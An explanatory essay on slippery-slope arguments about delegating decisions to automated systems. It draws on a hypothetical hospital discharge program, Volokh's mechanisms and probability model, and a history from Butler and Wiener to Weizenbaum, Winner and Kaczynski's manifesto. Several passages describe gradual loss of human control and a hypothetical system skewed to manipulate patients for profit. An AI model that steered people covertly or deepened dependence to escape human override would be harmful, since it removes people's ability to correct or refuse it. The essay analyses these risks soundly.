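# Slippery-slope fears about relying on automated systems for important decisions

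## What do people fear about machines making important decisions?

Hospitals, banks, employers, police forces and government offices use software to make or recommend decisions about people. The software ranks job applicants, scores credit applications, checks benefit claims and estimates how likely a transplanted kidney is to fail. Many people accept one of these uses but worry about what will follow. *Human-AI Interaction in Kidney Transplant Decision Support Systems* (Sassi, Eickmann and colleagues, 2026) reports on 36 telephone interviews with transplant patients in Germany, many of them joined by a spouse or other support person. Most wanted their doctor to use the software as an aid. One 57-year-old man also said it must never lead to a doctor who "no longer thinks" and then, "if we were to be very dystopian", to no doctor at all, only people who feed data to a machine and carry out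 its instructions.

That man described a slope but did not argue against the software. A slippery-slope argument is a claim that a first step should be avoided because it makes a later, worse step more likely. Someone making this argument can accept that the first step is harmless in itself and still object to it because they fear what it may lead to.

### What the software is, and why people use it

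An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person or recommends one to whoever decides. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* uses nearly the same definition for federal departments, covering any technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". The technology need not involve AI. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers fixed rules and statistical formulas as well as generative AI, as long as they do work that used to require judgment. It excludes a program that only rejects applicants under 18 where a regulation sets that age, since applying the limit takes no judgment. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, notes in *What's in a name?* that there is no agreed definition. It favours a broad one, even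 if this burdens organisations whose tools are simple.

Delegation means letting a system do some or all of the deciding that a person did before. The *Automation* chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2003 design standard defines automation similarly, as a device independently doing a job that a human formerly did. Delegation is a little broader, since it includes a doctor who reads a program's suggestion and then makes up her own mind. She has handed over some of the weighing of evidence but kept the choice.

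The reasons for delegating decisions to machines are mostly ordinary. The European Law Institute's *Guiding Principles for Automated Decision in the EU* (2022) lists handling huge numbers of cases affordably, cutting the cost of each transaction and helping people decide in complicated situations. The Canadian directive is meant to make decisions more efficient, accurate and consistent. Consistency is easy to undervalue. Two officials may treat the same application differently, or one official may treat it differently in the morning and in the evening, while a fixed set of rules gives the same answer each time. Delay also hurts people, since someone who waits four months for a careful human decision about a disability benefit goes four months without the money.

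Patients see these advantages too. Several who spoke to Sassi and colleagues expected the software to search more data than their doctor could, work faster, and flag values that looked wrong. Some thought it might seem more attentive than a doctor short of time. In *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a freelancer in the United States told Anthropic that its model Claude had pieced together a medical history and led to a correct diagnosis after more than nine years of wrong ones. Anthropic sells Claude and chose which stories to publish, so the story doesn't show how often this happens, but it does explain why a patient might want to delegate more.

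### Four degrees of delegation

How much of a decision people hand over to a machine varies a great deal. Suppose a hospital buys a program that compares a patient's blood results, temperature, prescriptions and nursing notes with those of past patients, then suggests the earliest date the patient could safely go home. One patient, Ruth, is 78 and recovering from a broken hip. She lives alone, up two flights of stairs.

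At the lowest level of reliance, the machine only advises. It might suggest that Ruth go home from the hospital on Thursday. Her doctor reads the suggestion, asks about the stairs at her home, and chooses Saturday instead, when her son can be there. If the doctor doesn't enter a date, the suggestion has no effect.

Next, the machine sets the default. The program now enters Thursday in the record as Ruth's discharge date, and the pharmacy, transport desk and bed office all work from that date unless the doctor changes it. She has the same power as before, but if she does nothing, Ruth now goes home on Thursday. A doctor with thirty patients will change some dates and leave the rest, and nobody who reads the record afterwards can tell whether she agreed with a date or never looked at it.

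At the third degree, the machine decides and a person reviews. The program issues Ruth's discharge order and the doctor's job is to catch bad orders, whereas with a default the doctor still signs the discharge and answers for it. Human review is a check by a person who can change or cancel an automated decision, so it depends on that person being able to intervene in practice. A doctor who has twenty seconds per order, or who must defend every cancellation to a manager, has little practical ability to do so.

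Finally, the machine decides alone. It issues the discharge order, an ambulance takes Ruth home on Thursday, and the bed office gives her bed to somebody else. Ruth can complain afterwards, and her complaint may change how the hospital treats the next patient, but by then she is already home with stairs to climb.

Other sources divide the scale differently. The Canadian guide calls a decision fully automated only when the system makes it on its own, and counts everything else as partial automation, from a summary that an officer reads to a final decision that an officer checks. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which concerns AI programs that plan and carry out tasks, names its five levels after the user's role, from an "operator", who calls on the program when needed, to an "observer", who can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch. Under Canada's directive,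 the permitted degree of automation also depends on the stakes. A system may decide without direct human involvement at the lower impact levels, but a human must make the final decision at the higher ones.

A decision can be more automated in practice than it is officially. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for EU institutions, discusses a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but in practice they frequently followed the tool's recommendation. The scholar Ben Wagner calls such arrangements "quasi-automation". The EDPS recommends that organisations treat a system as if it were deciding by itself when staff rely heavily on its advice. England's 2020 exam grading had a different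 problem. The regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group was watching but had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm, so it was not providing human review by the definition above.

A human alternative, unlike human review, lets people get the same service or decision from a person without using the automated system. Under human review, the machine sets Ruth's date for Thursday and a doctor may cancel it, while under a human alternative a doctor works out her date from scratch. A hospital can offer either without the other. The Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), a statement of principles, called for something close to a human alternative, in which people could opt out "where appropriate" and reach a person who can fix problems.

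Patients care about these distinctions. Asked whether AI should make decisions about his treatment, one of the kidney patients answered "together with the doctor, yes—on its own, no". Most outpatients surveyed for *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology* thought AI in health care would be useful, but they strongly opposed letting it decide by itself. A review of studies in general practice, *Exploring Primary Care Patients’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, found that opinion was more divided, with some patients willing to accept a system acting on its own if their doctor verified its recommendations. Patients in the reviewed studies also wanted the right to decide whether anyone used AI in their care at all, which means they wanted a human alternative.

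### Three fears

Worries about moving down this scale tend to run together in conversation. They come in three kinds, and each has its own feared outcome.

Gradual loss of control is a process in which people keep formal authority but can no longer change or refuse what systems decide. It can happen without any machine rebelling. Writing in *MIT Sloan Management Review*, Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum contrasted it with HAL, the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They worried that people are "unsuspectingly yet willingly" giving up decisions that used to rest on their own judgment, including moral judgment. In Ruth's hospital, every rule would still name the doctor as the person in charge of discharges. But the younger doctors would never have set a date themselves, the older ones would be out of practice, and the hospital would have planned its staffing around the program's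 dates.

The second kind of fear concerns manipulation for profit. Manipulation is influence that works by hiding its purpose or getting round a person's judgement, rather than by giving reasons. Philosophers usually distinguish it from both rational persuasion and coercion, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains, but they disagree about what it is. One influential account, by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, defines it as hidden influence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) takes the same approach to AI, and its definition centres on steering users covertly towards an objective they cannot see. But nagging and guilt trips are visible, and most people would call them manipulative too, so the definition used here also includes influence that openly gets round a person's judgement.

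The same output can be honest help or manipulation, depending on whom it serves. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an AI program that prompts someone to stand up. The prompt supports that person's interests if their vital signs point to a health risk, but it may be exploitative if its main purpose is to satisfy an insurer's rules about behaviour.

Suppose the company behind the discharge program earns a fee for every day of bed use it saves. It then has a conflict of interest, because the best output for the user may not be the most profitable one for whoever runs or pays for the system. The program could show Ruth that nine in ten patients like her do well if sent home on Thursday, or that one in ten is back in hospital within a month. Both statements could be true, but they would probably affect her differently. If the company picks the more cheerful one to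 earn its fee, and Ruth doesn't know about the fee, that is manipulation. If the hospital tells her openly that it prefers early discharge because it needs beds, she may still go home too soon, but nobody has manipulated her. Members of the public in the focus groups for *Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice* worried about this more open kind of conflict. One pictured a system that got more patients through appointments, when "that wasn't what the patient needed".

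People also fear compulsory use, in which the law, an employer's order, or the lack of any alternative forces them to use a system or be judged by it. Ruth's doctor may have orders to accept the program's discharge date, and the hospital may have no other procedure for sending patients home. For *Exploring Patient Participation in AI-Supported Health Care* (2025), Arbelaez Ossa, Rost and colleagues interviewed 21 patients at a Swiss hospital and 21 professionals who work with medical AI. The interviewees shared a view of AI as an unavoidable and potentially harmful force, and patients felt they had little influence over its development. Few people had encountered such systems in real care, so the interviews, which ended in May 2023, relied on imagined scenarios. They are therefore good evidence of what people expected but weak evidence of what hospitals have done.

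Each of these feared outcomes can make the others more likely. Say the discharge program begins as an adviser and works well. The hospital makes its dates the default, and when the nurse who used to coordinate discharges retires, nobody replaces her. Ruth's son then asks for a person to set his mother's date. Two years earlier the nurse could have done this in ten minutes, but now a doctor must leave other patients to do a job she has half forgotten. Depending on the program has made it hard for the hospital to offer a human decision, and an option this hard to provide tends to drop out of the leaflet without anyone voting to abolish it.

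Compulsory use also gives the company a stronger incentive to skew the program. If the hospital discharges 20,000 patients a year, setting every discharge date a quarter of a day earlier saves 5,000 bed-days, and the company collects a fee on each. While doctors are free to ignore the program, a company that pushes the dates too far will lose some of those fees, because doctors who notice will stop using it. Once every discharge has to go through the program, neither doctors nor patients can opt out. Users who cannot leave are worth more to the company, so it has a reason to deepen their dependence, for instance by tying the program to the bed-planning software so that the hospital cannot drop one without the other. Doctors who must accept the program's dates also get no practice at setting them, which leads back to the fear of losing control.

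None of this has to happen. The hospital could pay a flat fee, or keep a nurse who still sets dates by hand. Supporters of automation can also fairly reply that hospitals already depend on laboratory machines to do work no doctor could do by eye, and hardly anyone misses the lost skill. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) accept much of this. They argue that a programmer who can no longer write code alone may have lost nothing that matters if programmer and assistant together do better than the programmer used to. They worry much more about people losing control over their own values or the ability to make decisions. Reasonable people will disagree about whether choosing Ruth's date is more like reading a blood sample or more like deciding how much risk an old woman should run on her stairs.

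### Fear of the slide and objections to the first step

Much of the criticism of automated decisions is about the systems' present faults rather than what they might lead to. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), accepted that AI can bring real benefits for human rights but described harms already under way. It heard of systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and systems that flag workers for discipline without reasonable cause. The committee also objected that nobody can see why these systems produce the results they do, and that their speed and scale can spread a harm widely before anyone stops it. Other criticism is about errors. The EDPS recounts that England's care regulator raised concerns in 2018 about Babylon Health's symptom checker, which had missed signs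 of serious conditions such as heart attacks.

A slippery-slope argument starts from the opposite concession. In *Living on a Slippery Slope*, LaFollette (2005) defines it as granting that the first action is acceptable on its face, and that if everyone could stop there, nobody would have done anything very wrong. He thinks people would be wise to avoid such arguments in moral and political debate. Walton (2015), in *The Basic Slippery Slope Argument*, adds a loss of control. The person can stop at first, but loses that ability somewhere in a grey zone whose edges nobody can mark in advance. Walton holds that without this feature, the argument is only an ordinary warning about bad consequences, like the list of side effects on a medicine bottle. The discharge case has such a grey zone, since no one could name the month in which the ward lost the ability to set its own dates.

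The two kinds of objection need different answers. If the program learned mostly from patients with family at home, it will send people like Ruth home too early from the first day it is used. The hospital can test for that and correct or withdraw the program. But correcting it does nothing for the man who fears a doctor who no longer thinks. It may even give him more to fear, because a doctor has little reason to question discharge dates that are nearly always right.

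## When is a slippery-slope argument sound?

The patient who feared that software would lead to a doctor who no longer thinks did not explain how that would happen. Slippery-slope arguments often leave out this explanation, and the law professor Eugene Volokh tried to supply it in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003). He uses the term "slippery slope" for any case in which decision A, which you might like, materially raises the chance that others will bring about decision B, which you oppose.

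Volokh's definition is broader than Walton's, which includes a grey zone. For Volokh, the slide can be sudden, and the line between A and B can be perfectly clear. His definition also covers what "others" might do, so a doctor who would never let the discharge program send patients home by itself may still worry about what the next hospital board will do with it.

### How a first step makes a later one more likely

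A first step can make a later one cheaper. Volokh imagines a city deciding whether to put cameras on its street lamps, with the tapes wiped every day and no face recognition. Twenty percent of voters want no cameras, 20% want only this limited kind, and 60% would also like face recognition and permanent archives. But 30% of the people in each of the last two groups vote no because of the price. A proposal to start with face recognition therefore gets 42% and fails, while the limited cameras get 56% and pass. Once the city has paid for the cameras, the price objection disappears and face recognition wins with 60%. Nobody has changed their mind about privacy, but the voters who wanted only limited cameras have helped bring in the option they liked least.

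The discharge program could work the same way. Even to give advice, it needs digital nursing notes, a laboratory feed and a link to the bed office. Those are most of what it would need to decide alone, so once the hospital has built the database for advice, full automation might add little cost beyond changing the settings. Volokh also counts inexperience as a cost. A few years of advice would show how often the program's dates worked out, which a cautious board would want to know before going further. If the dates were bad, the board would be less willing to automate the decision.

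People may also prefer either extreme to the middle. Volokh wrote a newspaper article in favour of cameras that photograph drivers who run red lights. Readers pointed out that drivers could hide behind floppy hats and sunglasses, which would create pressure to fine the car's owner no matter who was driving. Some voters who would have thought that unfair at the start might support it later, because they think letting people flout the law is worse. Volokh didn't mind fining owners, but admitted he hadn't foreseen it. In the hospital, a manager who never wanted the program might decide that dates half the doctors ignore are the worst arrangement, and order everyone to follow them.

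A first step can change what people think is right. Most people don't have time to study every question, so they treat existing law as some evidence of what the law should be. In 1979 the US Supreme Court approved police tracking of the telephone numbers a person dialled. Volokh recalls that when Congress debated internet tracking in 2001, most people on both sides assumed the telephone ruling was correct and argued about whether web pages were like telephone numbers. He also cites a survey in which support for racial preferences in federal contracting rose from 43% to 57% when respondents heard that Congress had enacted them.

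Volokh expects this effect to be strongest where people have no firm views, trust the institution and find the question complicated. Automated decisions in hospitals fit that description fairly well. After three years of machine-set dates, new staff would probably see them as normal. That wouldn't necessarily be a mistake, since three years without serious trouble is some evidence that the dates are safe.

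Small changes can also get through because hardly anyone pays attention to them. Voters are busy, and reporters seldom cover the sixth or seventh step. Suppose one software update fills in the discharge field with the program's suggestion, the next asks doctors for a reason whenever they change it, and a third reports every change to a manager. Each update would take up one line in the release notes, and a doctor who objected to any one of them would look petty. A single proposal to take discharge decisions away from doctors would meet far more resistance.

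Whether a slippery-slope argument is sound also depends on who has influence after the first step. Volokh supposes that half of voters own handguns, and that 80% of owners and 25% of non-owners oppose a handgun ban. The ban loses, with 52.5% against it. If a costly training requirement later shrinks the owners to 40% of voters, opposition falls to 47% and the ban can pass, although neither group has changed its views. The same arithmetic applies to doctors who have set discharge dates by hand. As they retire, the people most likely to defend the skill become a minority. Meanwhile, the software company gains more money for lobbying and more employees whose jobs depend on the program.

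Winning can also make a side look stronger than it is, an effect Volokh calls political momentum. Legislators rarely know how much support a lobby has, so they guess from its last result. When the US House passed the Brady Bill, a gun-control measure, in 1991, Representative Charles Schumer announced that the National Rifle Association's "stranglehold" on Congress was broken. If a doctors' union fights the advisory program and loses, managers may take its next objection less seriously, and its own members may not bother to turn up.

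These effects can also run in the opposite direction. Defeat might make the union's members angry enough to organise properly, and a program that sent too many patients home early might lead the hospital to avoid automation for a decade. Volokh lists six ways in which gun registration might lead to confiscation and finds only two fairly plausible. Naming a mechanism is a start, but someone still has to show that it would operate in the case at hand.

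### Putting numbers on the risk

Volokh breaks the decision into how much you like A, how much you dislike B, and how likely A is to lead others to B. In symbols, the first step is worth taking if:

V(A) > [P(B given A) − P(B without A)] × C(B)

V(A) is the value of the first step on its own, and C(B) is the harm of the feared outcome in the same units. The two probabilities are the chances that B happens if people take the first step and if they don't.

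Suppose the advisory program is worth 10 points to the hospital and its patients, and a hospital where no doctor can set a discharge date would be 200 points worse than the present one. If the chance of ending up there is 8% with the program and 3% without it, the program adds 5 percentage points of risk. The added expected harm is 5% of 200, or 10 points, which equals the benefit. If the chance with the program were 7%, the added expected harm would be 8 points and the hospital should buy it, but at 9% the harm would be 12 points and the hospital should not.

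It is easy to forget the subtraction and reject the program because 8% times 200 is 16. But 3 of those 8 percentage points would be there without the program, perhaps because the health ministry is considering full automation for every hospital. If refusing the program made full automation more likely than buying it would, the right-hand side would be negative, and the risk of full automation would be a reason to buy the program.

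The obvious weakness is that nobody knows the probabilities. Even afterwards, it is hard to tell whether the first step caused the later one. Volokh notes that confiscation of some guns followed registration in England, New York City and Australia, but says it's impossible to be sure that registration helped cause the confiscation. Large harms make this problem worse. If the feared outcome were a loss of 2,000 points instead of 200, an extra risk of half a percentage point would cancel the program's entire value. Anyone who fears gradual disempowerment, in which society stops serving people once it no longer needs their participation, will rate the harm far higher, and the decision will then depend on a probability too small for anyone to estimate with confidence.

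Many slippery-slope arguments also involve a chain of steps, and the final outcome can be unlikely even when each step is likely. After the hospital buys the program, it might make the dates a default, then make them hard to change, then reduce the doctor to a reviewer, then drop the review, and finally lose the last person who can set a date by hand. If each of those five steps has an 80% chance and they are independent, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 95% each, it is about 77%.

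Showing that a chain is uncertain doesn't defeat the argument, because even a 33% chance can justify refusal. If the same outcome has a 3% chance without the program, the program adds about 30 percentage points of risk, and the expected harm is 60 points against a benefit of 10.

The steps may not be independent either. People who warn of a slope usually mean that taking one step makes the next more likely. If each of the five changes would have a 30% chance when the hospital considered it separately, multiplying gives about a 0.2% chance of all five. But if making the dates a default raises the chance of each later change to 90%, the chance of reaching the end is about 20%. One cause, such as a shortage of doctors, might also make all five more likely. Dependence can also lower the odds, since a scandal after the second step might prevent the remaining three. These calculations also cover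 only one route, and the hospital might reach the same end by another.

### Vague boundaries

A slippery slope is more likely when no clear line separates one kind of case from the next. Rizzo and Whitman, in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* (2003), illustrate this with a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the clearest case for taking some action and 0 the clearest case against. In their example, decision-makers follow precedent and treat two cases as alike if they are less than 0.1 apart. They act in a case at 0.95, so they also act in a similar case at 0.9, then at 0.85 and 0.8, until they are acting at 0.1, where they plainly should not. Each comparison looks reasonable, but the decision-makers wrongly assume that if one case is like a second, and the second is like a third, then the first must be like the third.

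Suppose the hospital lets the program discharge "straightforward" patients without a doctor. A healthy 30-year-old who has had her appendix out qualifies. So does a 45-year-old man with well-controlled diabetes, then a 60-year-old woman with a bad knee, and some years later Ruth, who is 78 and has stairs at home.

Rizzo and Whitman point out that the direction of the slide depends on which cases come first. If the hospital begins by ruling that Ruth needs a doctor's decision, then the next patient who resembles her needs one too, and eventually the 30-year-old is waiting until evening for somebody to sign a form. Supporters of automation can fairly call that a slippery slope too.

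In *Paternalist Slopes* (2007), the same two economists, Whitman and Rizzo, applied the idea to mild paternalism, meaning policies that steer people towards better choices while leaving them free to choose something else. They fear a slide from a default that people can refuse freely, to one they can refuse only at a cost, to one they cannot refuse. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who championed such policies, had written that the cost of exercising choice is "a continuum rather than a sharp dichotomy".

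Whitman and Rizzo's main example is a pension plan that enrols workers automatically. More workers join, but many stay in the cautious default investments. In a study they cite, the gain from higher enrolment and the loss from low contributions and returns roughly cancelled out. If the aim is to raise savings, the natural next step is a default with higher contributions. More workers may opt out of that, and then someone will propose making the plan compulsory. Automatic enrolment also gives workers less reason to learn about investing, so they may need more guidance later.

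Whitman and Rizzo add that a mild policy changes what counts as moderate. People tend to choose the middle option, and once the mild policy is in force, a somewhat stricter one becomes the middle. Smoking bans began on aeroplanes and in workplaces, then spread to restaurants and bars, and in parts of California to patios and beaches. Volokh quotes a health official in Princeton, New Jersey, who said in 1993 that there was no "slippery slope" from restricting cigarette machines to a total ban on smoking in public places. In 2000 her commission banned smoking in all public accommodations, including restaurants and taverns.

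Many people are glad that it did. An example like this shows that a prediction came true, or at least that one event followed the other, but it serves as a warning only to people who dislike the result. Whitman and Rizzo also do not think that a slippery slope is decisive, since a large enough benefit can justify the risk.

### What makes the argument convincing

Hahn and Oaksford (2007) argue in *The rationality of informal argumentation* that slippery-slope arguments can be strong or weak depending on their content. They explain the difference with Bayesian probability, the mathematics of how far evidence should change a belief. Logic textbooks, by contrast, have often listed the slippery slope as a fallacy.

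Slippery-slope arguments seem to persuade people partly through the similarity between the two ends of the slope. Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2011), in *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument*, found in three experiments that the more alike the two ends were, the more likely people were to put them in the same category. Anderson (2025), in *And the next thing you know*, summarises their results as showing that people's endorsement of the argument depended on the overlap between the two ends and on how probable they thought the steps were.

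If people who accept one practice stretch the category to include similar ones, then similarity helps cause a slide from one to the other, as well as making warnings about it believable. A doctor's default and a doctor's review look much alike on a screen, with the same date in the same box. A warning that one will turn into the other should therefore persuade more people than a warning that the default will lead to a hospital without doctors.

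Other influences have less to do with the quality of the argument. Haigh, Wood and Stewart (2016), in *Slippery slope arguments imply opposition to change*, found that people take these arguments to be about consequences. If someone says that legal cannabis will lead to legal cocaine, listeners infer that the speaker opposes legalising cannabis. According to Anderson, the same researchers found that the speaker's identity affects how persuasive the argument is.

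PsyPost reported on researchers who used ChatGPT to look for slippery-slope reasoning in more than 57,000 comments from political forums on Reddit. It was more common in conservative communities than in liberal ones, and comments that used it tended to get more upvotes. Upvotes show what a forum's members approve of, but neither upvotes nor experiments on what people find convincing show whether the predictions came true.

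### Objections

People usually reply to slippery-slope arguments that we can take a good step (A) now and refuse a bad one (B) later. The legal philosopher van der Burg put it this way, "If we can stop now, we will be able to stop in the future". Volokh answers that the two "we"s are different people. Those who like A and hate B may find, once A is in place, that others have enough votes for B. Whitman and Rizzo borrow a distinction from the philosopher Bernard Williams, between a line that someone can sensibly defend and a line that will hold in practice. Automated decisions add a further difficulty, because people can lose the ability to stop as well as the wish to. Voters who no longer object to B can still change their minds, but a hospital where nobody can set a discharge date can't stop relying on the system that does it.

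Still, a society often takes one step without taking the next. Volokh (2005), in *Same-Sex Marriage and Slippery Slopes*, describes a Tennessee court that refused in 1872 to recognise an interracial marriage from another state, warning that it would then have to accept incestuous marriages and harems. American law later accepted interracial marriage without accepting harems. He contrasts this with a 1989 *Boston Globe* editorial, which assured readers that a proposed anti-discrimination law would not put Massachusetts on a "slippery slope" to gay marriage. When the state's highest court later ruled in favour of same-sex marriage, it based part of its reasoning on that kind of law. Volokh, who supports same-sex marriage, uses the example to show that people had dismissed a prediction that turned out to be right.

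Another objection is that slippery-slope arguments favor today's opinions over later ones. If people who have lived with A come to like B, perhaps they have learned something. Volokh agrees that people who are unsure about B might treat A as an experiment, but thinks those who are confident B is bad should guard against others changing their minds. This reply seems weaker for automated decisions than for free speech, because how bad it would be for the program to decide alone depends partly on how well patients do under it, and nobody can be very confident about that before trying the earlier steps.

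Volokh accepts that refusing the first step also carries risks, and notes that blocking a modest measure can anger the public into demanding the drastic one. A hospital that turns down an advisory program and then cannot staff its wards might buy a fully automatic system in a hurry and with much less testing. The formula includes this risk as P(B without A), but people who warn of slippery slopes tend to leave that term out.

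Critics also say that slippery-slope reasoning would block every reform. In Volokh's example, creating a police department may lead to arming it, then to officers who shoot innocent people, and eventually to a police state. All of that has happened somewhere, but societies accept police departments because they need them. He concludes that the risk of a slope is one drawback among others. At most, it supports a presumption against small changes in areas people care about, and good evidence for a change can overturn that presumption.

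The philosopher David Enoch made a cleverer version of this complaint in 2001. He argued that people are bad at telling sound slippery-slope arguments from unsound ones, so using the sound ones will lead them to accept the unsound ones. Corner and Hahn point out in *Evaluating the Meta-Slope* (2007) that this is itself a slippery-slope argument. The evidence that people consider how probable the steps are gives some reason to doubt Enoch's argument, although they may judge those probabilities badly.

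Rizzo and Whitman note that a persuasive warning can stop people from taking the first step, so nobody finds out whether the slide would have followed. The historical record may therefore make slippery-slope warnings look less sound than they were. Critics of automation can also use this reasoning to excuse failed predictions, by crediting their own vigilance whenever a disaster doesn't happen.

Heeding a slippery-slope warning can mean losing a useful first step, which Volokh calls "slippery slope inefficiency." It happens when enough of the people who like the first step oppose it because they fear what comes next. In his camera example, the limited cameras pass with 56% of the vote, including 14 points from people who want the limited cameras but nothing further. If those people vote no out of fear, support falls to 42% and the city gets no cameras, although most voters were willing to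 pay for at least the limited kind.

The same thing could happen in Ruth's hospital. Doctors with thirty patients each might welcome a program that identifies patients who are ready to go home, and still vote against it because they don't trust the next board to keep it advisory. Patients well enough to leave would then stay an extra day or two until somebody noticed. Volokh suggests that a constitutional right which rules out B can free people to vote for A, so a firm guarantee against full automation might help the managers who want the program as much as the doctors who fear it.

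## How has the warning about handing decisions to machines been argued?

The doctors who vote against an advisory program because they distrust the next hospital board have predecessors in the nineteenth century. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist, sent a Christchurch newspaper a letter called "Darwin Among the Machines". Other writers have since reached similar conclusions for different reasons.

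### Dependence and speed

Butler's letter, reprinted in *Canterbury Pieces*, describes machines as a new kingdom of life that people are breeding. He argued that people keep making machines more delicate and better at regulating themselves, so "In the course of ages we shall find ourselves the inferior race." He expected machines to treat people kindly, as people treat horses and dogs, and thought people would probably be better off than before because the machines would need someone to feed and mend them. He still called for the destruction of every machine, and wrote that any claim that this was impossible proved the servitude had already begun.

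He judges whether people or machines are in control by whether people could stop using the machines. This test is useful but too broad. People can't give up farming or clean water either, yet few would say they are enslaved by them.

In Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), a scholar persuades a whole country that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". The citizens destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years, a cut-off they settle on after years of arguing over whether to spare a mangle that washerwomen use. It is hard to know how seriously Butler meant this. In a later preface he denied mocking Darwin and described the machine chapters as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy".

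He had argued nearly the opposite in 1865. "Lucubratio Ebria", another newspaper piece, describes tools as extra limbs, starting with a stick that an ancestor carried and later used as a lever. On that view, the discharge program just gives Ruth's doctor a longer arm. Both metaphors fit the doctor's situation, so neither shows whether she could still stop using the program.

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, thought people had dismissed Butler too quickly. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in living things and machines. Unlike Victorian machines, which had only power, the new ones did some of the thinking. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) added that the speed of machines was also a problem. He granted that people may eventually understand anything they build, but said a machine can finish its task before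 they do.

Wiener argued that an off switch is little help to someone who doesn't know when to press it. He compared such a person to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because no signals come back from the limbs. He also imagined a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum output. The owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

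As evidence he cited checkers programs that could beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of training. He concluded that such programs escape the "completely effective control" of their makers. That conclusion seems too strong for a board game, since a programmer who loses at checkers can still turn the program off. The point about speed has held up better. In August 2012 faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, while staff tried to find the fault. Speed matters much less on Ruth's ward, where the doctor has hours to look at a date.

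### Decisions that computers should not make

Joseph Weizenbaum's main objection to handing decisions to machines would apply even to a slow machine that was always right. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist in typed conversation. According to an essay on Edge, people's reaction to it startled him, and he became a critic of his own field. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarises the central distinction in his 1976 book of that name as one between deciding, which is calculation and can be programmed, and choosing, which takes judgment, including emotion. In a passage that *Judging Computation* quotes, he accepts that computers might reach correct judicial or psychiatric decisions in some cases, but "on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

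This is an objection to the first step, so evidence of accuracy doesn't refute it. Such evidence already existed in the 1950s, when the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 comparisons and found that simple statistical formulas matched or beat trained experts in 19 of them, on questions such as whether a criminal would reoffend. A supporter of automation can ask why a prisoner should stay in jail on a worse prediction just because a human made it. To defend his position, Weizenbaum has to accept some loss of accuracy, and people will disagree about how much is acceptable.

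Weizenbaum also made a slippery-slope argument that bringing in a computer may be an "irreversible commitment", because an organisation can't remove it once it is built into everything the organisation does. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972), he had already mocked the typical essay on the subject, which lists the good things computers have done and often claims that society would have collapsed without them. If that were true, society would already be unable to refuse them.

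Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, replied that competent managers understand the programs they use and can override them. An organisation could test whether Weizenbaum or Buchanan was right about it. Ruth's hospital, for instance, could switch the program off for a week and see whether patients still went home on sensible dates.

### Goals that change to suit the machine

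The political theorist Langdon Winner focused more on the society around a machine than on the machine itself. In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) retells Pertti Pelto's study of the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in Finland who took up snowmobiles in the 1960s because they made herding faster. One quick roundup replaced a winter spent close to the animals, and tame reindeer went wild. The herds shrank, possibly because the chase strained pregnant females. Many families who couldn't afford to buy and run the machines sold their reindeer and left herding, and a fairly equal society became a hierarchy "almost overnight". Nobody had chosen these effects when the herders took up the snowmobile.

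Winner called this pattern technological drift. He argued that a technology only works if people supply everything it needs, so one decision commits them to many more, even though machines don't act on their own. A city that runs on electricity, for example, has to keep building power plants. He compared these continuing obligations to those of having a child.

He also described "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their goals to fit the means they have. American schools taught what computer-scored tests could measure, and some people worried that pupils' writing was getting worse because multiple-choice exams didn't test it. The original goal in Ruth's hospital is for patients to recover, but the program counts bed-days and readmissions. After some years, the managers may come to define a good discharge by those two numbers, and they would then see no reason to override the program,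 though they still could.

Butler's test would miss that loss of control, which is also hard to detect because a critic can treat people's satisfaction with their new goals as proof that they have adapted. Goals sometimes change for good reasons, and institutions can change what they measure. For example, the College Board added an essay to its main admissions test in 2005, though it dropped the essay for most pupils in 2021.

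Believing in drift may also help cause it. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that technology may not drive history, but influential people's belief that it does has real consequences. For example, a hospital board may buy full automation only because it thinks full automation is inevitable.

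### Drift into dependence

Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematician, killed three people and injured 23 with homemade bombs between 1978 and 1995. The *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* published his manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future* (Kaczynski, 1995), under duress to try to end the attacks. In it, he asks readers to suppose that computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people. He thought people would let the machines make more and more decisions because the results were better, without deliberately handing over power or the machines seizing it. He expected that the decisions needed to keep society running would eventually be too complex for humans to make, and that turning the machines off "would amount to suicide".

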